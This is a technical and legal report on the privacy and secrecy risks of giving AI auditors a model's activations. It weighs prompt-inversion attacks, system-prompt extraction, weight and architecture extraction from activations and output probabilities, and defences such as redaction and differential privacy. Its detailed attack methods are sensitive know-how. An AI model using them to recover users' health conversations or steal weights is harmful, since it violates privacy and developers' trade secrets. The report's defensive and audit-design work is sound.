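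Token Basis Selection is an attack developed for deep layers. The attacker writes each input vector as a mixture of fixed basis vectors, passes the mixture through a function that bounds its values, and adjusts the proportions instead of the vector itself. This keeps the gradients at a manageable size. The attack needs about 4,000 weights for each position in Llama 3 8B, whereas an older attack needed more than 120,000, one for every token in the vocabulary.

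The researchers tested both attacks on the 32-layer chat version of Llama 2 7B, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. Token F1 combines the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered with the share of its output that was correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Layer | Attack | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
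| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

The table measures how well these particular searches work at different depths, so it doesn't show that late layers are fairly safe. SipIt took only slightly longer on the last layer of GPT-2 than on the first, and it recovered prompts exactly from the last layer in Słowikowski and Majewski's rerun. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed, but an auditor who asks for layer 78 of 80 because it is good for detecting lies should not present the choice as a privacy measure.

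Long prompts are harder to recover exactly, but the recovered text can still be readable. Dong and colleagues applied Token Basis Selection to the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets. It recovered none of them exactly. With the best settings, however, token F1 was 97.9 on mental health questions, 96.7 on medical ones, and above 92 on both sets of programming problems. On the longest prompt, a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, token F1 was 86.88. Roughly one token in eight was missing or wrong, but a reader would have little doubt about the patient's complaint. Many errors were similar words, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", while others were stray fragments of foreign languages.

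Some models are easier to invert than others. On long programming problems, the attack recovered 50% to 64% of prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Dong and colleagues suspect this result is due to a small difference in how the Qwen models compute attention, but they did not test that. Using a larger model gave little protection. The attack on Llama 3.3 70B took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the 8B model, but it still reached a token F1 of 88 on the mental health questions.

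The evidence for exact recovery comes mostly from short prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues timed SipIt on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, while a real conversation can run to thousands. SipIt needs more computation for longer prompts, because there are more tokens to find and each check has to take more preceding text into account. That may somewhat reassure a developer worried about mass surveillance of users, but much less so one worried about a determined attack on a single conversation.

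### Inverters trained on examples

An auditor who doesn't have the target model's weights can also train a second model to translate its activations into text. Dong and colleagues used T5-base, a small public model of the kind used for machine translation, and added a component that converts activations into a form it can read. The auditor runs their own texts through the target model, saves the activations, and trains the second model on the pairs. The second model can then translate users' activations without further queries to the target model, so a limit on queries would have to apply before the auditor receives any user data.

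The inverter worked very well on prompts like those it was trained on. Using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it exactly recovered 61% of prompts from the same collection of instructions as its training data, with a token F1 of 96.9. These prompts averaged 26 tokens. Attacks that used the model's weights did worse on similar prompts, although they were tested on a different model. The inverter's exact recovery fell to 13% on general requests from another dataset, which averaged 89 tokens, and to zero on a third set, which averaged 177 tokens, though token F1 on that set was still 73.

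For longer prompts, Dong and colleagues trained the inverter on about 9,500 general-purpose requests. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best version scored a token F1 of 90.8 on mental health questions but only 60.4 on programming problems, which were unlike its training data. One request containing a database table came out largely as placeholder symbols. Unlike a search, a trained inverter produces text that reads smoothly even when it fails. It may leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a long prompt, and an attacker may not notice.

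Training a probe requires the same kind of data as training an inverter, so an auditor who honestly collects several thousand prompts, with their activations at every position of a layer, has most of what they need to build an inverter. Dong and colleagues tried several defences, including adding noise, but none stopped the trained inverter without badly damaging the model's performance.

### When the attacker has only a related model

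Many companies adapt a public model rather than training their own, so an attacker who recognises the model family from the activations can use the public weights in place of the real ones. Using weights adjusted to imitate the target, Dong and colleagues reached a token F1 of 43 on mental health questions to a medical version of Llama 3 8B, and 31 on Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are far below what the correct weights allow, but the recovered text may still show what a conversation was about.

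*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in key-value caches. While a model writes a reply, it saves two vectors for every earlier token at each layer, a key and a value, so that attention doesn't have to recompute them. An auditor may receive this cache with the activations or instead of them. Each layer computes both vectors directly from the activation entering it, and a cache from any single layer is enough for an attack much like SipIt. The attacker tries likely tokens in batches of 256 and accepts one whose keys and values are unusually close to the leaked ones.

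Luo and colleagues tested prompt recovery on 1,000 real conversations with chat services. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure the longest sequence of words that the original and the reconstruction share in the same order. The attacker in these tests can also submit known texts and observe the resulting caches, as an auditor with query access can.

| Model under attack | Attacker's weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
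|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 7B, trained separately | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Further training of a public model thus protects the middle layers fairly well but the first layer hardly at all, at least against this attack. Luo and colleagues call the attack on the adapted model highly effective, which is true of the first layer but hard to reconcile with 0.12 in the middle layers. A model trained from scratch, with private weights, is much safer against someone who has only the cache, but not against an auditor who can have the developer's servers compute caches for candidate texts.

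In a cruder attack, Luo and colleagues loaded the cache into the model, appended the instruction "Repeat the previous content" and let the model write. The average score was 0.42, so the method rarely reproduces the exact words but often reveals what the user wanted. It needs the cache from all layers, which is a reason not to give auditors the cache from more than one layer.

### One vector, averages and features

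An auditor who receives only one activation per prompt has much less information to work from. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter to convert the last token's activation into input for a public language model, which then generated a reconstruction of the original text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the overlap in individual words was between 0.45 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model under attack. The reconstructions preserved the topic far better, scoring 0.86 to 0.92 when judged by another language model.

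To check that the public model wasn't just generating plausible encyclopedia text, the researchers trained the adapter on activations paired with unrelated passages. Performance collapsed, so most of what the model had recovered must have come from the activation.

Recovery gets worse as the text gets longer, since one vector has to represent more of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.30 for both 128 and 256 tokens, though the topic score was still at least 0.68. Recovery worked best from layers 10 to 15 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but from the 26th layer in Gemma 7B, so an auditor can't assume that a depth that is safe in one model is safe in another.

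Unfamiliar text is harder to recover here too. An adapter trained on Wikipedia recovered only part of the wording of short patient summaries from Mistral 7B's activations, with a token F1 of 0.26 out of 1 and a topic score of 0.64. It sometimes invented details, such as an implausible body mass index. These errors may not protect the patient much, because a reader could still learn the nature of the illness and also believe the false details. The attack needs a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues used 640,000 pairs of texts and activations for their main results and got worse results with 10,000, which would be easier to collect during an audit.

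An attacker may not need access to stored activations. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe next to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, that was running Llama 3.2 1B. They estimated the model's final activation from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, then used that estimate to reconstruct the meaning of the prompt, though not its exact words. This setup is very different from a data centre, but the attack shows that even an imperfect copy of a single activation can reveal what a prompt means.

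Averaging the activations over a reply, as in the lie-detection request described earlier, removes the separate activations at each position that SipIt needs. The closest evidence on how much such an average reveals comes from embedding models, which condense a text into one vector. Słowikowski and Majewski cite several earlier attacks that recovered coherent text from these vectors. The averages in an audit may reveal less, because they come from chat models, which aren't trained to summarise text in a single vector.

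The small size of the averages does not guarantee that the prompt stays private. Even after compression to 256 two-byte numbers, an average holds 4,096 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the average could in principle encode about 240 tokens. Most of that capacity surely goes to other information, and no search can recover the tokens one by one. But an auditor who has the reply, the compression matrix and query access can test a guess by putting a likely prompt in front of the reply, computing the average and checking whether it matches. If the user asked a common question about a common illness, a short list of guesses may be enough.

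An attacker who can run a sparse autoencoder can apply the same test to its features, comparing those of a candidate text with the leaked ones, one position at a time, without reconstructing the activation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that only one token will match, particularly if the developer reports just the few strongest features or rounds their values. But a developer who shares the strength of every feature should assume that the search works until they have tested it. Researchers often need the text itself to label the features, and in that case it doesn't have to be recovered.

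Output probabilities also leak prompts. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a translation model on 2.3 million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities. Without access to Llama's weights, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly and had a token F1 of 78. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, used the weights to search for the exact prompt and recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens. With random tokens on Qwen2.5 3B, recovery fell from 74% of four-token prompts to 3% of seven-token ones. According to the paper, activations at every position make the task easier because the attacker can find the tokens one at a time.

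### Whether activations are personal data

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their results that anyone who stores or transmits activations is handling the user's own words and should have the same data protection duties as for the prompt. They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. The two positions are compatible. Weights combine traces of an enormous number of texts, and it is hard to extract any particular one. An activation comes from one conversation, and the SipIt experiments show that the conversation's text can be recovered in full.

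The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, taking into account the cost, the time required and the available technology. Under this test, the invertibility theorem matters much less than the fact that recovery takes minutes on a single graphics processor, at least for short prompts.

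In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a comparable handover in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had no way to link the codes to the names. The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that data without names are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the Board's duty to tell the commenters who would receive their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the data. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

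Applied to an audit, this reasoning suggests that the activations are personal data for the developer, who holds the conversation and usually the user's account details. The developer would have to tell users about the auditor even if the auditor could not identify anyone. Whether the activations are also personal data for the auditor would depend on whether the auditor can recover the text and whether the text reveals who wrote it. "My doctor thinks I have cancer" fits many people. A long conversation that mentions a name, an employer and a clinic may fit only one, and names are among the tokens that Słowikowski and Majewski recovered most reliably. Long conversations are harder to recover in full, but a recovered one is more likely to identify the user. If it also concerns an illness, the GDPR's stricter rules on health data apply.

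In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a test of this kind to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. Until the EU's legislators adopt such a change, the existing definition applies as the Court interprets it. Under either version, an auditor who holds a full layer of activations and can query the model would struggle to argue that a conversation containing the user's name is not personal data for them. The argument would be stronger for an auditor with one averaged vector per conversation and no query access.

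## What activations reveal about the model

Activations contain information about the model that computed them, even when the auditor writes every prompt. Some of it is visible in the file without analysing the numbers.

### Facts visible in the file

For the six-token prompt about a cancer diagnosis, the complete activations of Olmo 3 7B form an array of 32 × 6 × 4,096 numbers. The auditor can read the number of layers, the number of tokens and the width from the array's dimensions. The token count is also a small clue to the tokenizer, since a different tokenizer might split the same prompt into seven tokens.

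Numerical precision is almost as easy to find. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. A developer could save the results as 32-bit numbers to hide this, but the last 16 bits of every number would then be zero.

Some large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Activations taken between layers don't show which experts were used, but an auditor may want that information. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an audit design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that includes expert routing alongside activations and steering. A routing record shows roughly how many experts the model has and how many each token uses, which would help a competitor estimate what the model costs to run.

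| What the developer may want hidden | What the auditor needs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Width | One activation | Count the numbers |
| Number of layers | Activations from every layer | Count the vectors per token |
| Numerical precision | A few activations | Inspect the number format |
| Expert routing | The routing record | Read it off |
| Base model | Activations for a set of known prompts | Train a detector |
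| System prompt | Activations at its tokens | Inversion |
| A weight matrix | Its exact inputs and outputs | Solve linear equations |

Even the small lie-detection request described earlier leaks some of this. It specifies layer 78 of an 80-layer model and requires both sides to agree on a random matrix with one column for each of the 8,192 numbers in an activation. A developer who wants to hide these figures could offer "a layer at about 97% of the depth" and generate the matrix itself. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer used the same matrix for every transcript.

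If the file includes activations at system prompt tokens, the system prompt is exposed to the same inversion attacks as user prompts. Withholding those activations may not do much to protect it, because *Just Ask* (2026) extracts system prompts from frontier models through an ordinary chat interface, without access to probabilities or internal states. The paper judges success by whether repeated attempts and different methods give consistent answers, which is good evidence but weaker than comparing them with the original. If the audit doesn't depend on the real system prompt, the developer can run it without a system prompt.

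### What outsiders learned from output probabilities

Some of these facts leaked before developers gave auditors any activations. In 2024 two groups worked out the width of commercial models from output probabilities. Both used the model's last step, $z = Wa$, in which the unembedding matrix $W$ turns the final activation $a$ into token scores. Olmo 3 7B has a width of 4,096, so the 4,096 numbers in $a$ determine all 100,278 entries in each score vector. After an attacker collects 4,096 independent score vectors, every further one is a weighted sum of those, so the number of independent vectors gives the width. Rounding makes these sums slightly inexact, so the attacker computes singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop.

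Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) needed full score vectors for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, but they knew of no commercial service that returned them. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and repeated this across the vocabulary.

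The attack found the widths of OpenAI's ada and babbage models (1,024 and 2,048) for $1 and $2, and recovered their whole unembedding matrices, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $4 and $12. Finding the width of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200, and the researchers estimated that recovering its matrix would have cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the researchers not to publish the one for gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

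Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 probability distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could only have inflated the count. From that width, they guessed that the model used about seven billion weights per token, but noted that a mixture of experts could have many more in total.

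Finlayson and colleagues also found that the leak can help identify a model, because the set of score vectors a model can produce works as a signature. This signature differed even between successive training checkpoints of one small model. An auditor could use it to check whether the model behind the public service is the one they examined. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

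### Solving for the weights of a linear layer

Carlini and colleagues could recover the unembedding matrix only up to a linear transformation because they never saw the activations it multiplied. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$Wa = (WG)(G^{-1}a),$$

so $W$ and $WG$ can produce exactly the same scores. An auditor who receives both $a$ and $z$ doesn't have this problem.

The same is true of any linear layer, meaning a step that only multiplies its input by a matrix. Suppose a layer of width 2 turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, 2) into (4, 6). The first row of its matrix must satisfy $w_{11} + w_{12} = 3$ and $w_{11} + 2w_{12} = 4$, so it is (2, 1). The same steps give (0, 3) for the second row, so two pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to determine all four weights.

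At width $d$, the auditor needs $d$ pairs with linearly independent inputs. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$,

$$Y = WX \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}.$$

Each token in a prompt supplies one input-output pair, so at width 4,096 a single prompt of about 4,096 tokens could be enough to reveal a square matrix of 16.8 million weights, in a file of about 67 megabytes. A layer that also adds a constant needs one more pair. The prompt has to be varied, particularly for the first layer. In models like Olmo, that layer's input depends only on the token, so a repeated token adds no new information.

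*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) uses these equations against systems that hide activations by shuffling the numbers in them. Once the attacker aligns the shuffled vectors, the equations give a matrix whose rows and columns are out of order. If the orders match between consecutive layers, the stolen matrices work as well as the originals.

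Rounding makes the solution less exact. If $E$ stands for the rounding errors in the outputs, the auditor obtains

$$\hat{W} = (WX + E)X^{-1} = W + EX^{-1}.$$

Rounding makes this attack harder but does not rule it out. In bfloat16, it changes each output by up to about 0.4%. The factor $X^{-1}$ magnifies these errors in directions where the inputs hardly vary, and activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. But the auditor can collect more pairs and solve by least squares. If the errors are independent, using four times as many pairs roughly halves the error in the estimate. The weights are usually stored in a coarse format too, so a close enough estimate can be rounded to the exact value.

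A developer therefore has to check whether the requested data include both the input and output of a linear layer, which is easy to overlook. An activation at $\ell = 0$, before the first layer, is a row of the embedding matrix. With query access to that level, an auditor could use two prompts that fill Olmo 3 7B's context window to read all 100,278 rows of its embedding matrix, which is about 6% of the model's weights. Final activations together with full output scores reveal the unembedding matrix. The activations entering a layer, together with that layer's key-value cache, reveal the matrices that compute the cache. Many models rescale the activations before applying these matrices, but the auditor can repeat that calculation.

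Averaging over tokens doesn't prevent someone from recovering a linear layer's weights $W$, because the layer's average output is $W$ times its average input (plus any constant). It only means each text supplies one input-output pair instead of one per token. Averaging therefore helps protect users but may do little to protect the weights.

### Why a whole block gives away much less

Auditors usually ask for activations between layers, and here the developer is much safer. Subtracting the activation before layer $\ell$ from the one after it isolates $F_\ell$, everything the layer computes. But $F_\ell$ contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them. Attention includes a softmax, and the small network after it, called the feed-forward network, has in many current models the form

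$$y = W_o\big(\sigma(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curved function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The auditor can no longer write the outputs as linear equations in the unknown weights.

Recovering even the feed-forward weights alone takes a lot of work. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, assumed an attacker who can feed any vector $x$ into such a network and read the output $y$. They nudged the input in pairs of directions to measure how the output curves, which gave candidates for the directions of the rows of $W_g$. They then worked out the sizes and signs of those rows, along with the other two matrices, by comparing the outputs for $x$ and $-x$.

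On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model of width 1,024, the full attack on one block took about 28.5 million queries and recovered the weights behind 128 of its 1,024 outputs. The typical error in reproducing the block's output was below 0.001%. An auditor who could see the vectors inside the block would need only 1,024 pairs for $W_g$ and $W_u$ and 3,072 for $W_o$. One long prompt could supply these pairs, compared with 28.5 million chosen inputs for the attack, which is a good reason to refuse access to the inside of a block unless the audit needs it.

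Shi and Fu got those results with 64-bit arithmetic, which commercial services don't use. When they ran a Qwen block in bfloat16, on 192 of its input coordinates, the typical error rose to 4.6% and only 2.2% of the recovered weights were exactly right. They didn't increase the number of queries to compensate, so an attacker who made more queries might do better.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on rounding. Its attack targeted a simpler kind of feed-forward network in small image classifiers of width 64. With 8,193 queries, it recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows with an average cosine similarity above 0.91 to the true directions. Rounding the outputs or adding noise sharply reduced this similarity at first, but making larger changes to the input restored it to 0.92 and 0.91, respectively.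 Another 12,000 queries were enough to fit the remaining weights, and a classifier containing the copied block agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. Recovering the row directions takes at least $2d^2 + 1$ queries for a network of width $d$, or 33.6 million at width 4,096.

Both attacks require chosen inputs, so they matter most when the auditor can steer the model. Ordinary steering changes activations between layers, and the model then rescales and mixes them before they reach the feed-forward network. But an auditor who can directly replace the network's input and read its output has the access these attacks require. In principle, each token could then carry its own query, so a 4,096-token prompt could carry 4,096 queries, and Shi and Fu's 28.5 million queries would fit into about 7,000 prompts. A developer who limits prompts rather than tokens would badly underestimate how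 many queries an auditor can make.

Nobody in these studies stole a whole language model. Shi and Fu say that recovering an individual block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how an attacker could learn attention weights from outputs, but the result applies to a simplified setting, and its authors don't expect it to have immediate implications.

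### Recognising the base model

A company that builds on a public model may not want to say which one, but the shape of the activations can narrow down the candidates. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers of width 3,584, which is fairly distinctive, but Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B all have 32 layers of width 4,096.

Dong and colleagues could tell models apart by their activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's activations stay close to those of its base. For each known base model, they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress activations and rebuild them. An autoencoder rebuilds activations more accurately when they resemble those it was trained on, so the base whose autoencoder makes the smallest error is the likely match.

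They tested the method on about 200 descendants of Llama 3 8B, including fine-tuned models and merges of several models, and on 13 unrelated models. Running 500 ordinary prompts through each model was enough to separate most of the descendants from the unrelated models. They traced the few apparent failures to models whose origins they had misjudged from the names. Combining three autoencoders, for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, then let them sort models into the right family almost perfectly. The method only works for families that the attacker has prepared for, but popular base models are few enough to make that practical.

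An auditor may have a legitimate reason to identify the base model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that their signature could show that a company is selling a model whose licence forbids commercial use, although some fine-tuning would make the test fail.

### Training a copy on activations

A competitor doesn't need the original weights to benefit from a model. In distillation, a developer trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first. The student usually learns from the first model's text or output probabilities, but activations can serve as an extra target. If $a_i$ is the original's activation at token $i$ and $b_i$ the student's, the training loss becomes

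$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\| P b_i - a_i \right\|^2,$$

where $P$ is a trainable matrix that converts between the two widths and $\lambda$ sets how much the activations count.

How much activations help a competitor train a student model depends on which outputs the competitor already has. Text reveals only one token per position, so a final activation of 4,096 numbers gives much more information. But a competitor with the full output probabilities gains little from the final activation, because the probabilities already determine it up to a linear transformation (and sometimes a constant). Earlier layers could add more, since they show intermediate steps and would let the competitor train parts of the student separately.

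There is little evidence on the size of the gain. Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to match the middle-layer activations of two related models on about 9,500 prompts, to invert those models' activations more accurately. On programming prompts, this raised token F1 from 19 to 30 for a medical version of Llama 3, but only from 16 to 17 for Llama 3.1. They didn't measure whether the copies became more capable, or compare them with copies trained on text alone.

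Volume probably matters more in practice. An audit with 2,000 conversations of 150 tokens each produces 300,000 tokens. That is very little for training a capable model, and a competitor can buy far more text as an ordinary customer. Activations from a model's hidden reasoning deserve more care because some developers don't show customers that reasoning in full, and an auditor who can invert the activations would recover text especially useful for distillation.

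### Which secrets help competitors and which help attackers

OpenAI said nothing about GPT-4's architecture, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. These concerns apply to different secrets. Width, depth, precision and expert routing mainly interest competitors, who could learn how a rival gets good results at low cost. Knowing the base model or system prompt is more useful to attackers, who can practice on the base model's public weights or look for gaps in the prompt's instructions. The model's own weights are valuable to both, because a competitor could run the model without paying for its training and an attacker could remove its safety training. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count states among the likely thieves.

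Developers tend to keep all of this secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells secure enclaves for such audits, report that labs see leaks of weights and architecture as the main obstacle to deeper access, and that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Finlayson and colleagues argue against hiding a model's width, because knowing it neither lets a competitor reconstruct the unembedding matrix nor improves the competitor's own model, and openness helps customers notice unannounced changes. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the one layer they extracted, but worried that later attacks would go further.

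Finlayson and colleagues are right that width alone is worth little, and OpenAI allowed publication of the widths of models it had retired. But some architectural details deserve more protection. A current model's expert routing, for example, could reveal an expensive design choice that outsiders can't easily infer. The weights of a closed model aren't public knowledge either. Refusing to share one layer's activations because they would reveal the width therefore protects very little, but a developer has good reason to withhold matched inputs and outputs of a linear layer, which could reveal its weights.

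### What trade-secret law requires

A developer can share a trade secret with an auditor and keep its legal protection, but only if it takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, require this, and they protect only information that has commercial value because it is secret. In an audit, reasonable steps would normally include a confidentiality agreement, access only for named people, and a record of what they received. Tlaie and Farrell recommend using confidentiality agreements alongside technical controls.

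Confidentiality alone may leave a gap, because neither US nor EU trade secret law generally treats reverse engineering as theft. US law does not count it as an improper means of acquiring a secret. EU law allows people to study and test a product they lawfully hold, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. The agreement should therefore explicitly bar the auditor from using the activations to reconstruct weights, identify the architecture or train another model, with exceptions for anything the audit itself has to establish.

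## Removing information before activations are handed over

A contract can forbid an auditor from reconstructing users' conversations, but it doesn't help if the auditor breaks it or someone steals the activations. Removing information before handing the activations over protects users in those cases too. The developer can change the text before the model reads it, share summaries instead of individual activations, or make the numbers less precise. Changing the text usually protects users best, because a detail the model never reads can't reach its activations.

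### Prompts written for the audit

If the auditor wrote the prompts, even a perfect inversion of the activations recovers only the auditor's own text. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all work as usual, but the developer's secrets are no better protected.

The drawback is that the results may not hold for real users. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. The researchers trained probes on medical questions in textbook wording to detect whether a model's answer was correct, then tested them on textbook wording and on the wording of patients, clinical notes and casual speech. Across four models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. When the researchers shuffled the correctness labels before training, the average fell to 0.49, about chance level, so the probes had learned something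 about correctness itself.

Real conversations differ from test prompts in more than wording, so an auditor can't use test prompts to measure how often a model lies to its users. To help the auditor write more realistic prompts, the developer can describe the typical lengths, languages and topics of real conversations without sharing the conversations themselves.

### Personal details removed from real prompts

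Redaction means finding and replacing names, addresses, employers and similar details in a conversation. The developer has to do this before running the model, because deleting only the activations at a name would leave traces of the name in the activations at later tokens.

If redaction works, an attacker who recovers the whole prompt still doesn't learn whose it was, and auditors can still use every audit method. But some sensitive text, such as "My doctor thinks I have cancer", contains no name to remove. Other details, such as a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job, identify someone only in combination. Redaction tools also miss some identifying details. If 2,000 conversations contain five each, a tool that catches 99% of them leaves 100 in the file.

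The audit loses some realism, because the model might have answered the redacted text differently. A placeholder such as "[NAME]" could also make a conversation look like a test. An invented name of the same kind avoids that, as long as the tool uses it consistently. The developer should also redact the original reply, since it may repeat the user's name. The developer can then run the edited conversation through the model without generating a new reply.

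### Averages, counts and probe scores

The developer can also keep the activations and release only the results of calculations on them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a precedent at the video platform Dailymotion, which gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation, and the company reviewed it and let it run on the real records. Without seeing those records, the researchers learned that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

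An auditor can do a lot with such results. Subtracting the average activation over a model's honest replies from the average over its lies gives a simple probe, and Heidari and colleagues built their steering directions from averages similarly. A sparse autoencoder can supply counts of how often each feature is active. But the auditor can't look up the individual conversations behind a surprising number.

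An exact average can still expose one person. Suppose the developer releases the average activation for 1,000 users, then releases the average for the remaining 999 after one deletes their account. An auditor can multiply each average by its number of users and subtract the second result from the first to get the deleted user's exact vector.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. A randomised calculation $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's contribution, and any set of results $S$,

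$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the published result would have been almost as likely if one person's data had been replaced with someone else's. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this replacement can make a result at most about 11% more likely, apart from $\delta$, a tiny allowance for failure. Each further release from the same data adds to the total $\varepsilon$.

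The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as one person's contribution. For activations, a contribution should include everything computed from all of a user's conversations, at every token and layer. If the developer counts each conversation separately, the $\varepsilon$ for a user with 20 conversations is 20 times larger than stated. Counting each token or activation value separately gives users almost no protection.

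Differential privacy adds very little error to counts. In an audit of 10,000 users, with one conversation from each, a probe might flag some replies as lies. One person can change the number of flagged conversations by at most one, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 conversations, out of 10,000. If each user could contribute up to 20 conversations, the standard deviation would be 28, out of as many as 200,000.

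For activations, the cost depends on how many people the developer averages over. Suppose each person contributes one vector, and the developer shortens any vector longer than $C$ to that length. One person can then move an average over $n$ people by at most $2C/n$. A standard formula for Gaussian noise gives the standard deviation needed in each number of the vector:

$$s = \frac{2C}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

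With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and a width of 4,096, the noise in an average over 10,000 people is about 7% as long as $C$. In a single person's activation, it would be about 680 times as long as $C$, so an auditor could learn nothing useful from it. Differential privacy therefore works well for publishing statistics about activations but not for handing over individual ones.

A developer may instead release a probe's score for each conversation. A two-byte score holds at most 16 bits, too few to specify one token from a large vocabulary, so it can't contain the prompt. The score can still be sensitive if, for example, it measures the user's political leaning.

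Releasing a score for every token is riskier. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that one number per token may be enough to identify it. They consider a sum of an activation's entries, weighted by random numbers with standard deviation one. At width 4,096, the sums for two different activations have at least a 32% chance of differing by 1/64 or more of the total difference between the activations. They did not test an attack on such sums, and a trained probe's weights aren't random, but releasing only one rounded score per conversation avoids the problem.

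### Selected positions and pooled vectors

An auditor who has to train new probes needs vectors, but may not need many. The developer can hand over only the last token's activation, the activations from the reply, or an average over the reply. Each option rules out SipIt's token-by-token search for the prompt. Simple probes can still work very well on averages, as they did in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test. Averaging is worse for sparse autoencoders, because it can blur a feature that was active on only one word.

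Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a tiny sample is safe, because it may be enough to reveal what a conversation was about. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports tests on Granite, an IBM model that keeps part of its memory in a recurrent state, a block of numbers it updates as it reads. A random sample of 8,192 of those numbers, or 0.149% of the state, was enough to identify the condition in a person's record 68.8% of the time in one run and 82.8% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. With 32 numbers chosen for the purpose, accuracy was 75%. The test was small, with 64 records from 32 people, and a recurrent state differs from the activations auditors usually receive.

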